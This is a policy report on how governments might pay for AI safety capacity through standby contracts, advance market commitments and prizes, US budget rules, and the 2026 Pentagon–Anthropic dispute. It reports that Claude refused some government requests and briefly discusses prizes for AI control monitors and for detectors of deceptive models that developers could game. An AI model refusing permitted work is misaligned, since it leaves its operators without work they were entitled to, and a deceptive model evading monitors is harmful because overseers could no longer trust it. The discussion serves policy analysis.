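In the model, a contract that specifies capacity can get even a monopoly to provide the best level of capacity. This is a good argument for reserving AI safety capability with a standby fee instead of paying per test or per repair, because a small team with a long queue is not much use in an emergency. However, the argument relies on capacity being easy to measure, and the skill and readiness of a team of engineers are harder to measure than a number of doses.

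### The $1.5 billion vaccine commitment

The first advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year when the scheme began. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

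The scheme avoided the flaw in a simple subsidy by linking money to promised supply. According to Gavi's *How it works*, each manufacturer committed to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received the same share of the fund in return. A firm that promised 50 million doses a year was entitled to 25% of the fund, or $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification.

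Manufacturers also needed to believe that six donors would pay over many years. The World Bank held the donors' money and promised to pay Gavi on schedule even if a donor paid late or defaulted. In exchange, it received a premium of 0.3% on the donors' unpaid grants. The guarantee was substantial, since by March 2013 the donors had paid only $652 million of the $1.5 billion.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020 the scheme had supported three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved, which is very cheap. These figures measure the value of the vaccine, but we can't tell from them how many of those children would have received it without the commitment.

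To estimate that, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The comparison covers only two vaccines, and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

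Gavi's final evaluation found that the commitment increased supply by giving manufacturers more confidence in demand, and probably led to higher coverage than other vaccines achieved. It found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in development, and suggested that demand might have been high anyway because the disease was so common. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also credited other programs and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization. Snyder himself says in Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market* that the research would probably have gone ahead anyway to serve customers in rich countries.

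*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is more critical. It points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries needed an affordable price more than a new invention. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute, an Indian competitor, was awarded only 5%, in 2020. MSF also found that the two large firms expanded production only enough to meet their contracts, which were based on demand forecasts that were too low. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

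Overall, this is fairly good evidence that a credible promise can increase the supply of a product that nearly exists, but poor evidence that it can bring about an invention. The shortages also suggest that tying payment to capacity works only as well as the buyer's forecast, because a supplier has little reason to build more than the contract requires. Likewise, an AI agency that reserves twenty engineers should expect to get only twenty, even in an emergency that requires sixty.

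The two sides also disagree about the price. MSF argues that the scheme's designers knew too little about the manufacturers' costs and could have set a ceiling below $3.50. Kremer and colleagues reply that what matters is the lowest price a firm would accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% chance that the firms would refuse $2, though that threshold depends on how donors would otherwise have used the money. They also concede that, since both firms stayed when the price fell to $2.90, at least one would probably have accepted less than $3.50 from the start.

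### Antibiotic subscriptions and a first customer for chips

Britain is trying two of the other approaches to paying for antibiotics. Doctors should hold some new antibiotics in reserve for infections that older drugs can't cure, so a company paid per packet may earn little from a valuable drug. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes a fixed yearly fee instead, based mainly on an assessment of the drug's value to the health service. The pilot covered two antibiotics, with a fee of £10 million a year, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*.

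The health service is now expanding the scheme, with a budget of £100 million a year. Each contract will pay between £5 million and £20 million a year, depending on the drug's assessed value, and will include a performance component (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*). Contracts will initially run for up to three years.

The expansion is running late. NHS England invited bids in August 2024 and planned to start the contracts on April 1, 2026. In June 2026, a health minister told Parliament that a panel was still assessing the drugs, that awards were likely in November and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson 2026, *Antimicrobials*).

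A subscription for access to unreleased AI models could use similar value bands, with higher fees for models that can do more damage and therefore need more testing. However, an AI agency has no equivalent of the established methods that the antibiotic panel can use to measure health benefits. It also can't spend two years on the assessment, because the company would have replaced the model several times by then. The agency would probably do better to base the fee on the company's costs and update it with each new model.

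Britain's commitment for AI chips is closer to the vaccine scheme. An early press report, *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, described a £100 million "first customer" promise, modeled on the purchase of COVID vaccines. The government would commit in advance to buying inference chips (chips for running trained models) that met set performance standards. By June 2026 the sum had grown to £150 million, part of a £400 million budget for chips in a new national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reported that month that the government would award the commitment during the summer.

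The purpose is mainly industrial, but Raconteur's *UK AI funding* notes that ministers have not guaranteed that the money will go to British firms. The state has invested in OLIX, a British chip company that the University of Bristol mentions as a possible beneficiary (UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). A government that owns part of a bidder gains if that bidder wins, which is a reason to let someone else judge the bids. Chip bids should be fairly easy to judge because engineers can measure a chip's speed, energy use and price, but an equally clear standard for AI safety is much harder to write.

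### Paying for AI safety results

Several people have proposed paying for AI safety by results. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends advance market commitments where the technical milestones are clear, such as secure computing clusters for training large models. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney reviews the field area by area and thinks hardware for verifying how companies use their chips is the most promising. One example is a device that would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. A government could offer a prize for a working prototype or commit to buying a set number of devices.

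Delaney is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment. AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to, is easier to specify than alignment but harder than some other goals. A prize for control might require a supervising system to catch a stated share of a stronger model's harmful actions using a fixed amount of computing power.

Suppose a government promises $50 million for a tool that detects 95% of deceptive models. A tool that flags every model would qualify, so the specification also needs a limit on false alarms. Developers will tune their tools to the test models if the government publishes them. Even if it keeps them secret, it has to build deceptive models for the test, and these may differ from a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. A tool that passes legitimately might still fail on the next generation of models.

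A government can deal with part of this by using secret tests, changing them regularly and withholding some of the payment until the tool has worked on newer models. It would then be buying good performance on a demanding test, which may be well worth paying for as long as nobody treats it as proof that a model is safe.

A panel of experts could judge results that are too hard to specify. Delaney mentions a possible prize of billions of dollars for solving alignment, awarded only if a diverse panel agreed with great confidence that someone had done so. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, so one large prize is a poor fit. Researchers may also work to please the judges, and investors will hesitate to fund years of research if they can't predict the panel's decision.

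As another safeguard, the vaccine scheme had recipient countries pay part of the price, so a vaccine that met the specification but that nobody wanted would have earned little. A subsidy for AI security tools could also require the user to pay a share. This would work for a tool that protects a company's own secrets, but not for one that exposes the company's failures to outsiders, because the company might refuse to buy it when it works well. For such tools, the paying user should be a public agency or an independent evaluator.

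Results-based payments can also reward work that would have happened anyway. The vaccine developers already had rich customers, and AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from making embarrassing mistakes. Snyder considers Alzheimer's disease a poor target for an advance commitment because a successful drug would be enormously profitable without one. By the same reasoning, a government should not offer a prize for making coding assistants more reliable.

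The problem affects reservation contracts too. In the testing unit example, suppose the company would have helped for free in half of all emergencies. The contract then adds help only in the other half, but the government pays the standby fee and the call price regardless. Each use would have to prevent $180 million of harm instead of $90 million. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards without being paid, so this is a realistic possibility, at least when a company wants its own product back on sale.

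Advance commitments also take a long time to set up. The Center for Global Development, a think tank whose researchers promoted the original vaccine idea, says few other commitments have followed because they are expensive and slow to design and few institutions can run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" with standard contracts and arrangements for checking results. That could be especially useful for AI, because the vaccine commitment launched two years after the pledges, and a specification for testing AI models could go out of date in that time.

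Prizes and advance commitments therefore seem most useful for security hardware and a few well-defined monitoring tools. They can't replace a standby contract, because a company has no duty to keep a team ready once it has been paid.

### What to pay a company that has no rivals

The conditions for a deal allow a range of fees rather than a single fair price. Suppose each use of the testing unit would prevent $400 million of harm. The company needs a standby fee of at least $20 million, and the government would gain from the contract at any fee below $97.5 million. If several companies could run the unit, competition would push the fee toward $20 million. If only one can, it may ask for $80 million and claim that the work costs that much.

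Officials can check some of that claim. Commercial customers already buy computing by the hour, and recruiters know roughly what safety engineers earn. The commercial work that the company gives up is the hardest item to check, since only the company knows how much a month of an engineer's time is worth to its next product. The government could insist on seeing cost records, as MSF recommends for vaccines, and limit the fee to audited costs plus a stated profit. This gives the company a reason to run up its costs, so the contract should also set a ceiling on the fee.

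Snyder suggests comparing the product with similar ones and talking to people who used to work in the industry, although their loyalties may be unclear. He also suggests making possible targets compete for funding before choosing one. Once a government has announced that it will fund a vaccine for a particular disease, every manufacturer has a reason to exaggerate the cost. A manufacturer that exaggerates while several diseases are still competing for the money may lose the whole program.

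An AI agency could do the same by inviting proposals for eight kinds of reserve capability and announcing that it will fund only the best three. This should work for testing units, monitoring services and tools for cyber defenders. It would work less well for repairs, because a cheap contract with one developer doesn't help when another developer's model fails. If a government says it must have a repair contract with every leading company, it loses most of its bargaining power.

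When the benefits are large, paying somewhat too much can be sensible. In the $400 million case, the government gains $77.5 million a year on average if it pays $20 million, and $67.5 million if it pays $30 million. The higher offer is therefore better if there is more than about a 13% chance that the company would refuse the lower one. But if each use prevents only $130 million of harm, a $30 million fee leaves the government with no gain.

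The estimate of the benefit therefore matters as much as the estimate of the cost, and the company has an interest in exaggerating both. An agency should get its estimate of the harm from people who won't receive any of the fee, and set its maximum fee before the company names a price.

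## How annual budgets weaken a long-term promise

The $20 million standby fee for the emergency testing unit covers the company's costs only if the government pays it for all five years. A US agency can rarely guarantee that, because Congress usually funds agencies one fiscal year at a time, and both Congress and the White House can delay, cut or withdraw the money afterward.

### From authorization to payment

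If CAISI wanted to sign the five-year contract, the process would normally start with an authorization, a law that sets up or continues a program and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it through fiscal year 2032, which ends on September 30, 2032. But an authorization provides no money, so passing the bill would not give CAISI anything more to spend.

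The money for a purchase commitment comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a set amount for a specific purpose. Congress is supposed to pass twelve appropriations bills before each fiscal year starts, and the bill that funds the Commerce Department also covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The promise fails if Congress provides no money, or less than the contract requires.

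The wording of a budget instruction can also weaken a promise. Federal Budget IQ reported that the statement accompanying the 2026 bill directed at least $55 million to AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but only "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less without breaking the instruction. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) used "up to" again in its report on the 2027 bill, and told NIST to fund a new grant program on AI chip security from the same money.

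Appropriations are often late. President Trump signed the 2026 Commerce bill on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress covers such gaps with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding level. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains that a continuing resolution generally blocks new programs unless Congress writes in an exception, called an anomaly. CAISI could argue that the testing unit continues existing work, but it would still have to find $20 million in a budget held near last year's level. A stopgap can also last all year, as one did in fiscal 2025.

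If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, agencies without other money shut down. The government shut down for 43 days in 2025, according to Townhall's *It's Official* (2026). Parts of the Department of Homeland Security then closed from February 14 to April 30, 2026, the longest shutdown on record for a federal department (The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026)). A company can often keep working on a contract that already has funding, but invoices and approvals may be delayed. At $8 million a year, keeping the testing unit ready for 43 days costs about $0.9 million. A large AI developer could easily cover that, but a small evaluation nonprofit might not be able to. The officials who would call on the unit might also be furloughed, though the law lets some employees keep working to protect life and property.

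Even after an appropriation is signed, the agency has to wait for the money. According to a NIST budget presentation, the agency's spending plan goes through the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and Congress before NIST receives the funds. In March 2026, that year's plan was still under review in the executive branch (NIST, 2026).

Congress can also take money back through a rescission, a law that cancels funds it has already provided. The president may propose one and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the proposal so late in the fiscal year that the money expires during those 45 days if Congress does nothing. The Trump administration used this method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025. The Democrats who will lead the appropriations committees from January consider pocket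 rescissions illegal and will probably insist on restricting them, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

Officials may also spend slowly, or not at all. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their research money. The foundation campaigns against the administration's research cuts, but the Senate's draft 2027 bills do contain new reporting requirements for spending plans.

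Most of these dangers shrink once the agency signs a funded contract. The agency then "obligates" the money, or legally commits it to the contract, and rescissions mostly take money that agencies haven't yet obligated. But for a five-year contract, the agency can usually obligate only the first year's fee, and the fees for later years have to go through the whole process again.

### Why an official can't just sign for five years

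The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend or commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law allows it. An employee who breaks this rule can be fired, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime.

Government contracts therefore often include a clause that makes payment depend on available funds. Under the standard version, the government owes nothing for a later year until the contracting officer, the official who signs on its behalf, has the money and confirms this in writing. Many "five-year" service contracts commit the government to only one year, with an option to renew for each of the other four. On those terms, the company would spend $60 million on the testing unit in return for a firm promise of $20 million. Courts have made the government pay in some cases where funding fell short, but a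 company can't count on that when it decides whether to build.

The rule has a good purpose. In the nineteenth century, agencies sometimes spent a year's money in a few months and then asked Congress for more when they already owed suppliers. Annual decisions also let Congress stop paying for something that has become useless, as a testing unit easily could when AI models change every few months. A five-year promise is better only if the capability takes years to build or pay off, so the government doesn't need one to buy computing time that a company already sells by the hour.

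### What the risk of cancellation costs

Suppose the company expects a 20% chance of cancellation each year, including the first. It has to build the unit before the first decision, and each decision comes before that year's fee and upkeep fall due. The chance of receiving the first fee is then 80%, the chance of also receiving the second is 64%, and so on. The expected number of paid years is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ = 2.69.

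Each paid year leaves the company $12 million after upkeep, so it can expect to recover about $32 million of the $60 million it has spent. (As before, the call price just covers the cost of a call, and the calculation ignores interest.) To break even on average, it needs a fee of $8 million + $60 million / 2.69, or about $30.3 million a year.

| Years paid | Chance | Company's result with a $20M fee | Company's result with a $30.3M fee |
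|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −$60M | −$60M |
| 1 | 16% | −$48M | −$38M |
| 2 | 13% | −$36M | −$15M |
| 3 | 10% | −$24M | +$7M |
| 4 | 8% | −$12M | +$29M |
| 5 | 33% | $0 | +$52M |
| Average | | −$28M | $0 |

With the $20 million fee, the company loses money two-thirds of the time and never makes a profit, so it should decline. Even with the higher fee, it loses money almost half the time, so a cautious company would ask for more.

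Because of this mistrust, even a government that keeps its word would pay about $152 million over five years for the same unit, instead of $100 million. The higher fee also rules out some worthwhile contracts. With a 25% chance of a call each year, each use must prevent at least $131 million of harm to justify the contract, compared with $90 million at the original fee. If each use would prevent $110 million of harm, only a trusted government could make a deal.

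Small improvements in reliability are therefore valuable. With a 10% yearly risk of cancellation, the break-even fee falls to about $24.3 million, and with a 5% risk it falls to about $22 million. Nobody knows the cancellation risk for AI safety commitments, because there are no past contracts from which to estimate it. The risk probably varies from year to year, and may be highest after an election or when a few quiet years have made the reserve look unnecessary.

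### Hold-up and the value of waiting

A government can also hurt the company without canceling. Once the company has built the unit, hold-up means it will accept any fee above its $8 million annual upkeep, and annual budgets let the government exploit this every year. Suppose the government pays $20 million in the first year, then says Congress has cut the program and offers $10 million a year from then on. The company would accept, and after five years it would have recovered, after upkeep, only $20 million of its $60 million investment.

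Even if the agency is telling the truth about its budget, the company can't easily distinguish a real shortage from a bargaining tactic. It loses the same amount either way, so honest officials don't remove the problem.

In some ways, hold-up should be less severe for AI than for vaccines, because engineers and chips can go back to commercial work, while a vaccine plant may have few other uses. The company would mainly lose what it built specifically for the government, such as a secure facility that meets government standards or tests designed around classified threats. The company may also gain power over the government. If no other company can do the work, it can demand a much higher fee at renewal, once the government depends on it. A firm multiyear price protects the government from that demand and also protects the company's investment.

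A company that fears these problems can also wait a year to see what Congress does. Suppose the fee is a generous $35 million, which leaves $27 million a year after upkeep, and Congress is equally likely to provide lasting funding or none. If the company builds now, it either gains $75 million over five years or loses $60 million, for an average gain of $7.5 million. If it waits and builds only once the funding is secure, it collects four fees instead of five, and either gains $48 million or loses nothing. Its average gain is then $24 million, so waiting is better even though building now is profitable on average.

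The delay leaves the government without this protection for a year. It may also make the money harder to get, if appropriators don't want to fund a reserve that no company has agreed to build.

### CAISI's budget

A company deciding whether to trust CAISI would probably look first at the center's budget. CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The standby fee for one testing unit is $20 million, twice what CAISI received in each of those years.

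CAISI has also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings its funding to about $15 million a year by the Institute for Progress' count. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to improve federal agencies' computer systems. The fund's own budget has been erratic, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Congress gave it $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021, an extra $1 billion in 2021 and $50 million in 2023, then rescinded $100 million in 2024. Its managers now prefer agencies to repay new loans in full. Such a loan can pay for a single project but is poorly suited to an annual fee.

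There is wide support for giving CAISI more resources. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the administration's plan to more than double CAISI's budget in 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues for a much larger center with its own high-security computers. The proposals differ greatly in size, and none has yet given CAISI money to spend.

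| Who proposed it | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| House Appropriations Committee | Up to $15M | Recommended appropriation for 2027 |
| Bill to write CAISI into law | $20M | Authorization for 2027–2032, approved in committee |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26M | Estimate for basic testing and standards |
| The administration | $28M | Budget request for 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84M | Estimate for all the tasks in the administration's AI plan |
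| Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | $100M | Amendment, withdrawn |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67M–$155M | Estimate, plus $155M–$275M to set up |

The House committee offered CAISI barely half of what the administration requested. Yet it would give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.3 billion, far more than the administration's request of $854 million. White House support therefore doesn't guarantee CAISI a budget, even when the committee funds NIST generously.

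Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a House rule as a reason for the lower figure. The rule keeps bills from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million in this case.

Even the larger budgets would leave little for reservation contracts. The Institute for Progress' $84 million estimate sets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $7 million. A single testing unit would cost almost three times as much. A reservation contract would need its own line in the budget, or a partner with more money, such as the Defense Department.

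The Institute for Progress also lists money that the executive branch could move without a new appropriation. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time investments, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which would suit set-up costs better than annual fees. If the government paid $40 million of the testing unit's $60 million at the start, the company could break even with a fee of about $15.4 million, despite a 20% yearly risk of cancellation. Other agencies could also buy testing from CAISI, so the fee wouldn't depend on a single budget.

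### The 2027 budget in December 2026

The government is running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, 2026, and as of December 5 Congress had not passed a replacement. By late November the House had passed only three of the twelve appropriations bills for 2027 and the Senate had passed none, according to Akin. Senate appropriators have published drafts of all twelve, but Akin expects the drafts to serve only as a basis for negotiation.

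Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, said he had heard nobody talk of finishing the bills now (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). OMB has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap lasting until March 31 (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). Some Democrats would prefer an earlier date, since they take control of both chambers on January 3 and could then write the final bills themselves. On December 5, Representative Joe Courtney predicted an extension into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

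A shutdown is still possible. Three Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders, an independent, want any stopgap funding bill to forbid spending on the war with Iran. Their demand is unrelated to AI, but it could delay CAISI's money.

If the extension runs to March 31, CAISI will spend half of fiscal 2027 at roughly its 2026 level. Akin's list of exceptions includes NASA's moon program, missile defense and submarines, but not CAISI. A company that began negotiating a contract in October 2026 might not find out until spring whether there was money for it. The Defense Department would face a similar delay, because the current stopgap bars it from starting new programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

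### Ways to promise more than one year

Congress has created several exceptions to the annual cycle. One is the multiyear contract, which commits the government for up to five years instead of leaving the later years as options. A civilian agency can sign one if its need is firm and it can set aside, at the start, either the full price or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of ending the contract early. For the testing unit, the second option would require $20 million for the first year's fee and up to $48 million for set-up costs that the company would not yet have recovered. The maximum total of $68 million is less than the full price of $100 million but nearly seven times CAISI's annual appropriation.

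The armed forces use multiyear contracts to keep production lines busy. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear purchases of munitions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*. Congress is willing to make long promises, at least for weapons it expects to need in large numbers. It might be harder to convince Congress that the need for a particular kind of AI testing will remain stable for five years.

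Congress can also appropriate money that does not expire, as it has in recent years for NIST's research funding, which includes CAISI's. CAISI could save this money over several years, then obligate the whole sum for a contract, and could keep using it during a shutdown. But an agency with $10 million a year has little to save, and Congress may be tempted to rescind a large unspent balance, as it did with the Technology Modernization Fund.

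An advance appropriation is money that Congress approves now for future fiscal years. Two laws from 2021 and 2022 supplied $1.391 billion in this way to Commerce, Justice and science agencies for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the testing unit, Congress could appropriate $20 million for each of the next five years in a single law. A later Congress could still repeal that funding, but only by passing a new law. Under annual budgets, the program loses its funding if Congress fails to agree, so an advance appropriation would protect the company from deadlock.

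The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president commit to buying materials or technology needed for national defense if industry would not otherwise supply them in time. These commitments can last up to ten years and include advance payments. The act's definitions cover some services, but it is unclear whether an emergency AI testing unit would qualify. The commitments are exempt from many contracting rules, but the Antideficiency Act still applies, so the government needs appropriated money to back them.

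The legal authority for these commitments is also renewed only for short periods. The stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in September extended expiring authorities for defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Such extensions usually end with the stopgap, so Congress will probably have to renew them again by December 11. If they lapse, the Defense Production Act lets the government carry out commitments it has already made, but the government could not make new ones until Congress acted.

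### Britain and the European Union

In its June 2025 Spending Review, the British government set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their investment budgets until March 2030. Parliament still approves the money each year, but a government with a majority almost never loses that vote, and Britain has no equivalent of a US government shutdown.

UK AISI also has much more to spend than CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at nearly $90 million a year, almost six times CAISI's $15 million. The Associated Press' comparison with CAISI's $10 million appropriation gives about $80 million. A $20 million standby fee would take roughly a quarter of UK AISI's budget, which is a lot for one contract but possible.

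British plans can change too, especially after an election. In August 2024, weeks after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said the previous government had never set aside the money. They revived the Edinburgh project the following year. A supplier in Britain should ask whether a promise is in a department's budget or only in a press release, and whether the contract binds the next government.

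The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027, and agrees on annual budgets within them. Each annual budget separates commitments, the sums the European Commission may sign for, from payments, the sums it may pay out that year. The Commission can therefore commit the full cost of a contract when it signs and pay over several years. For the testing unit, such a contract would be much closer to a five-year promise than an American contract with one firm year and four option years.

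However, the long plan makes it harder to respond to new needs. EU leaders settled most of the current limits in 2020, before governments spent much on AI safety, so a large reservation contract would have to compete for small reserves or take money from another program. The limits also expire at the end of 2027. For a contract signed now, the Commission could keep paying after that date from money it had already committed, but funding for any later years not covered by those commitments would depend on the next seven-year budget.

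## How changes in rules and political disputes affect suppliers

A five-year contract carries risks for a company even if the government has set aside money for all five years. The government may change the program's terms, for example by demanding new rights over the company's models. It may also exclude the company from government work or act against it as a regulator, perhaps through a different office than the one that signed the contract. If these risks add a 5% chance each year that the contract ends, on top of a 20% yearly budget risk, the testing unit's break-even fee rises from $30.3 million to about $33.4 million.

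In 2026 Anthropic experienced all three. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one company, whose relations with the administration were unusually bad.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

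In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

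On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from sensitive government systems, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly given a US company this label.

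The government's main argument was that the military must be able to rely on its tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the company's terms would constrain the military more than the law does. He later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

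Claude had refused some government requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favors the Pentagon, mentions requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would go beyond the two limits in the court record.

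The argument about reliability is serious. A commander can't pause an operation to find out whether a model will refuse, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations to carry out. But this is mainly a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

### Two courts, two answers

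On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, not a disagreement over contract terms. She noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose another vendor.

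On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system would fail when needed. They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

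In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that under the ruling a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Anthropic faces no government-wide ban. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided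 by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A supplier can't count on the courts to save its contract in time. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions in her case within a month, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon doesn't have to move them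 back even if Anthropic eventually wins.

A contract for safety work might not have escaped the dispute. Within about a week of the president's order, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons had sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and offices of the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, had removed Anthropic's products (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). But the government never completely stopped dealing with the company. Michael told Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a deal, and from April several agencies worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. A supplier in this position can't easily tell whether it has lost a customer permanently or is still negotiating.

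### The June export controls and GPT-5.6

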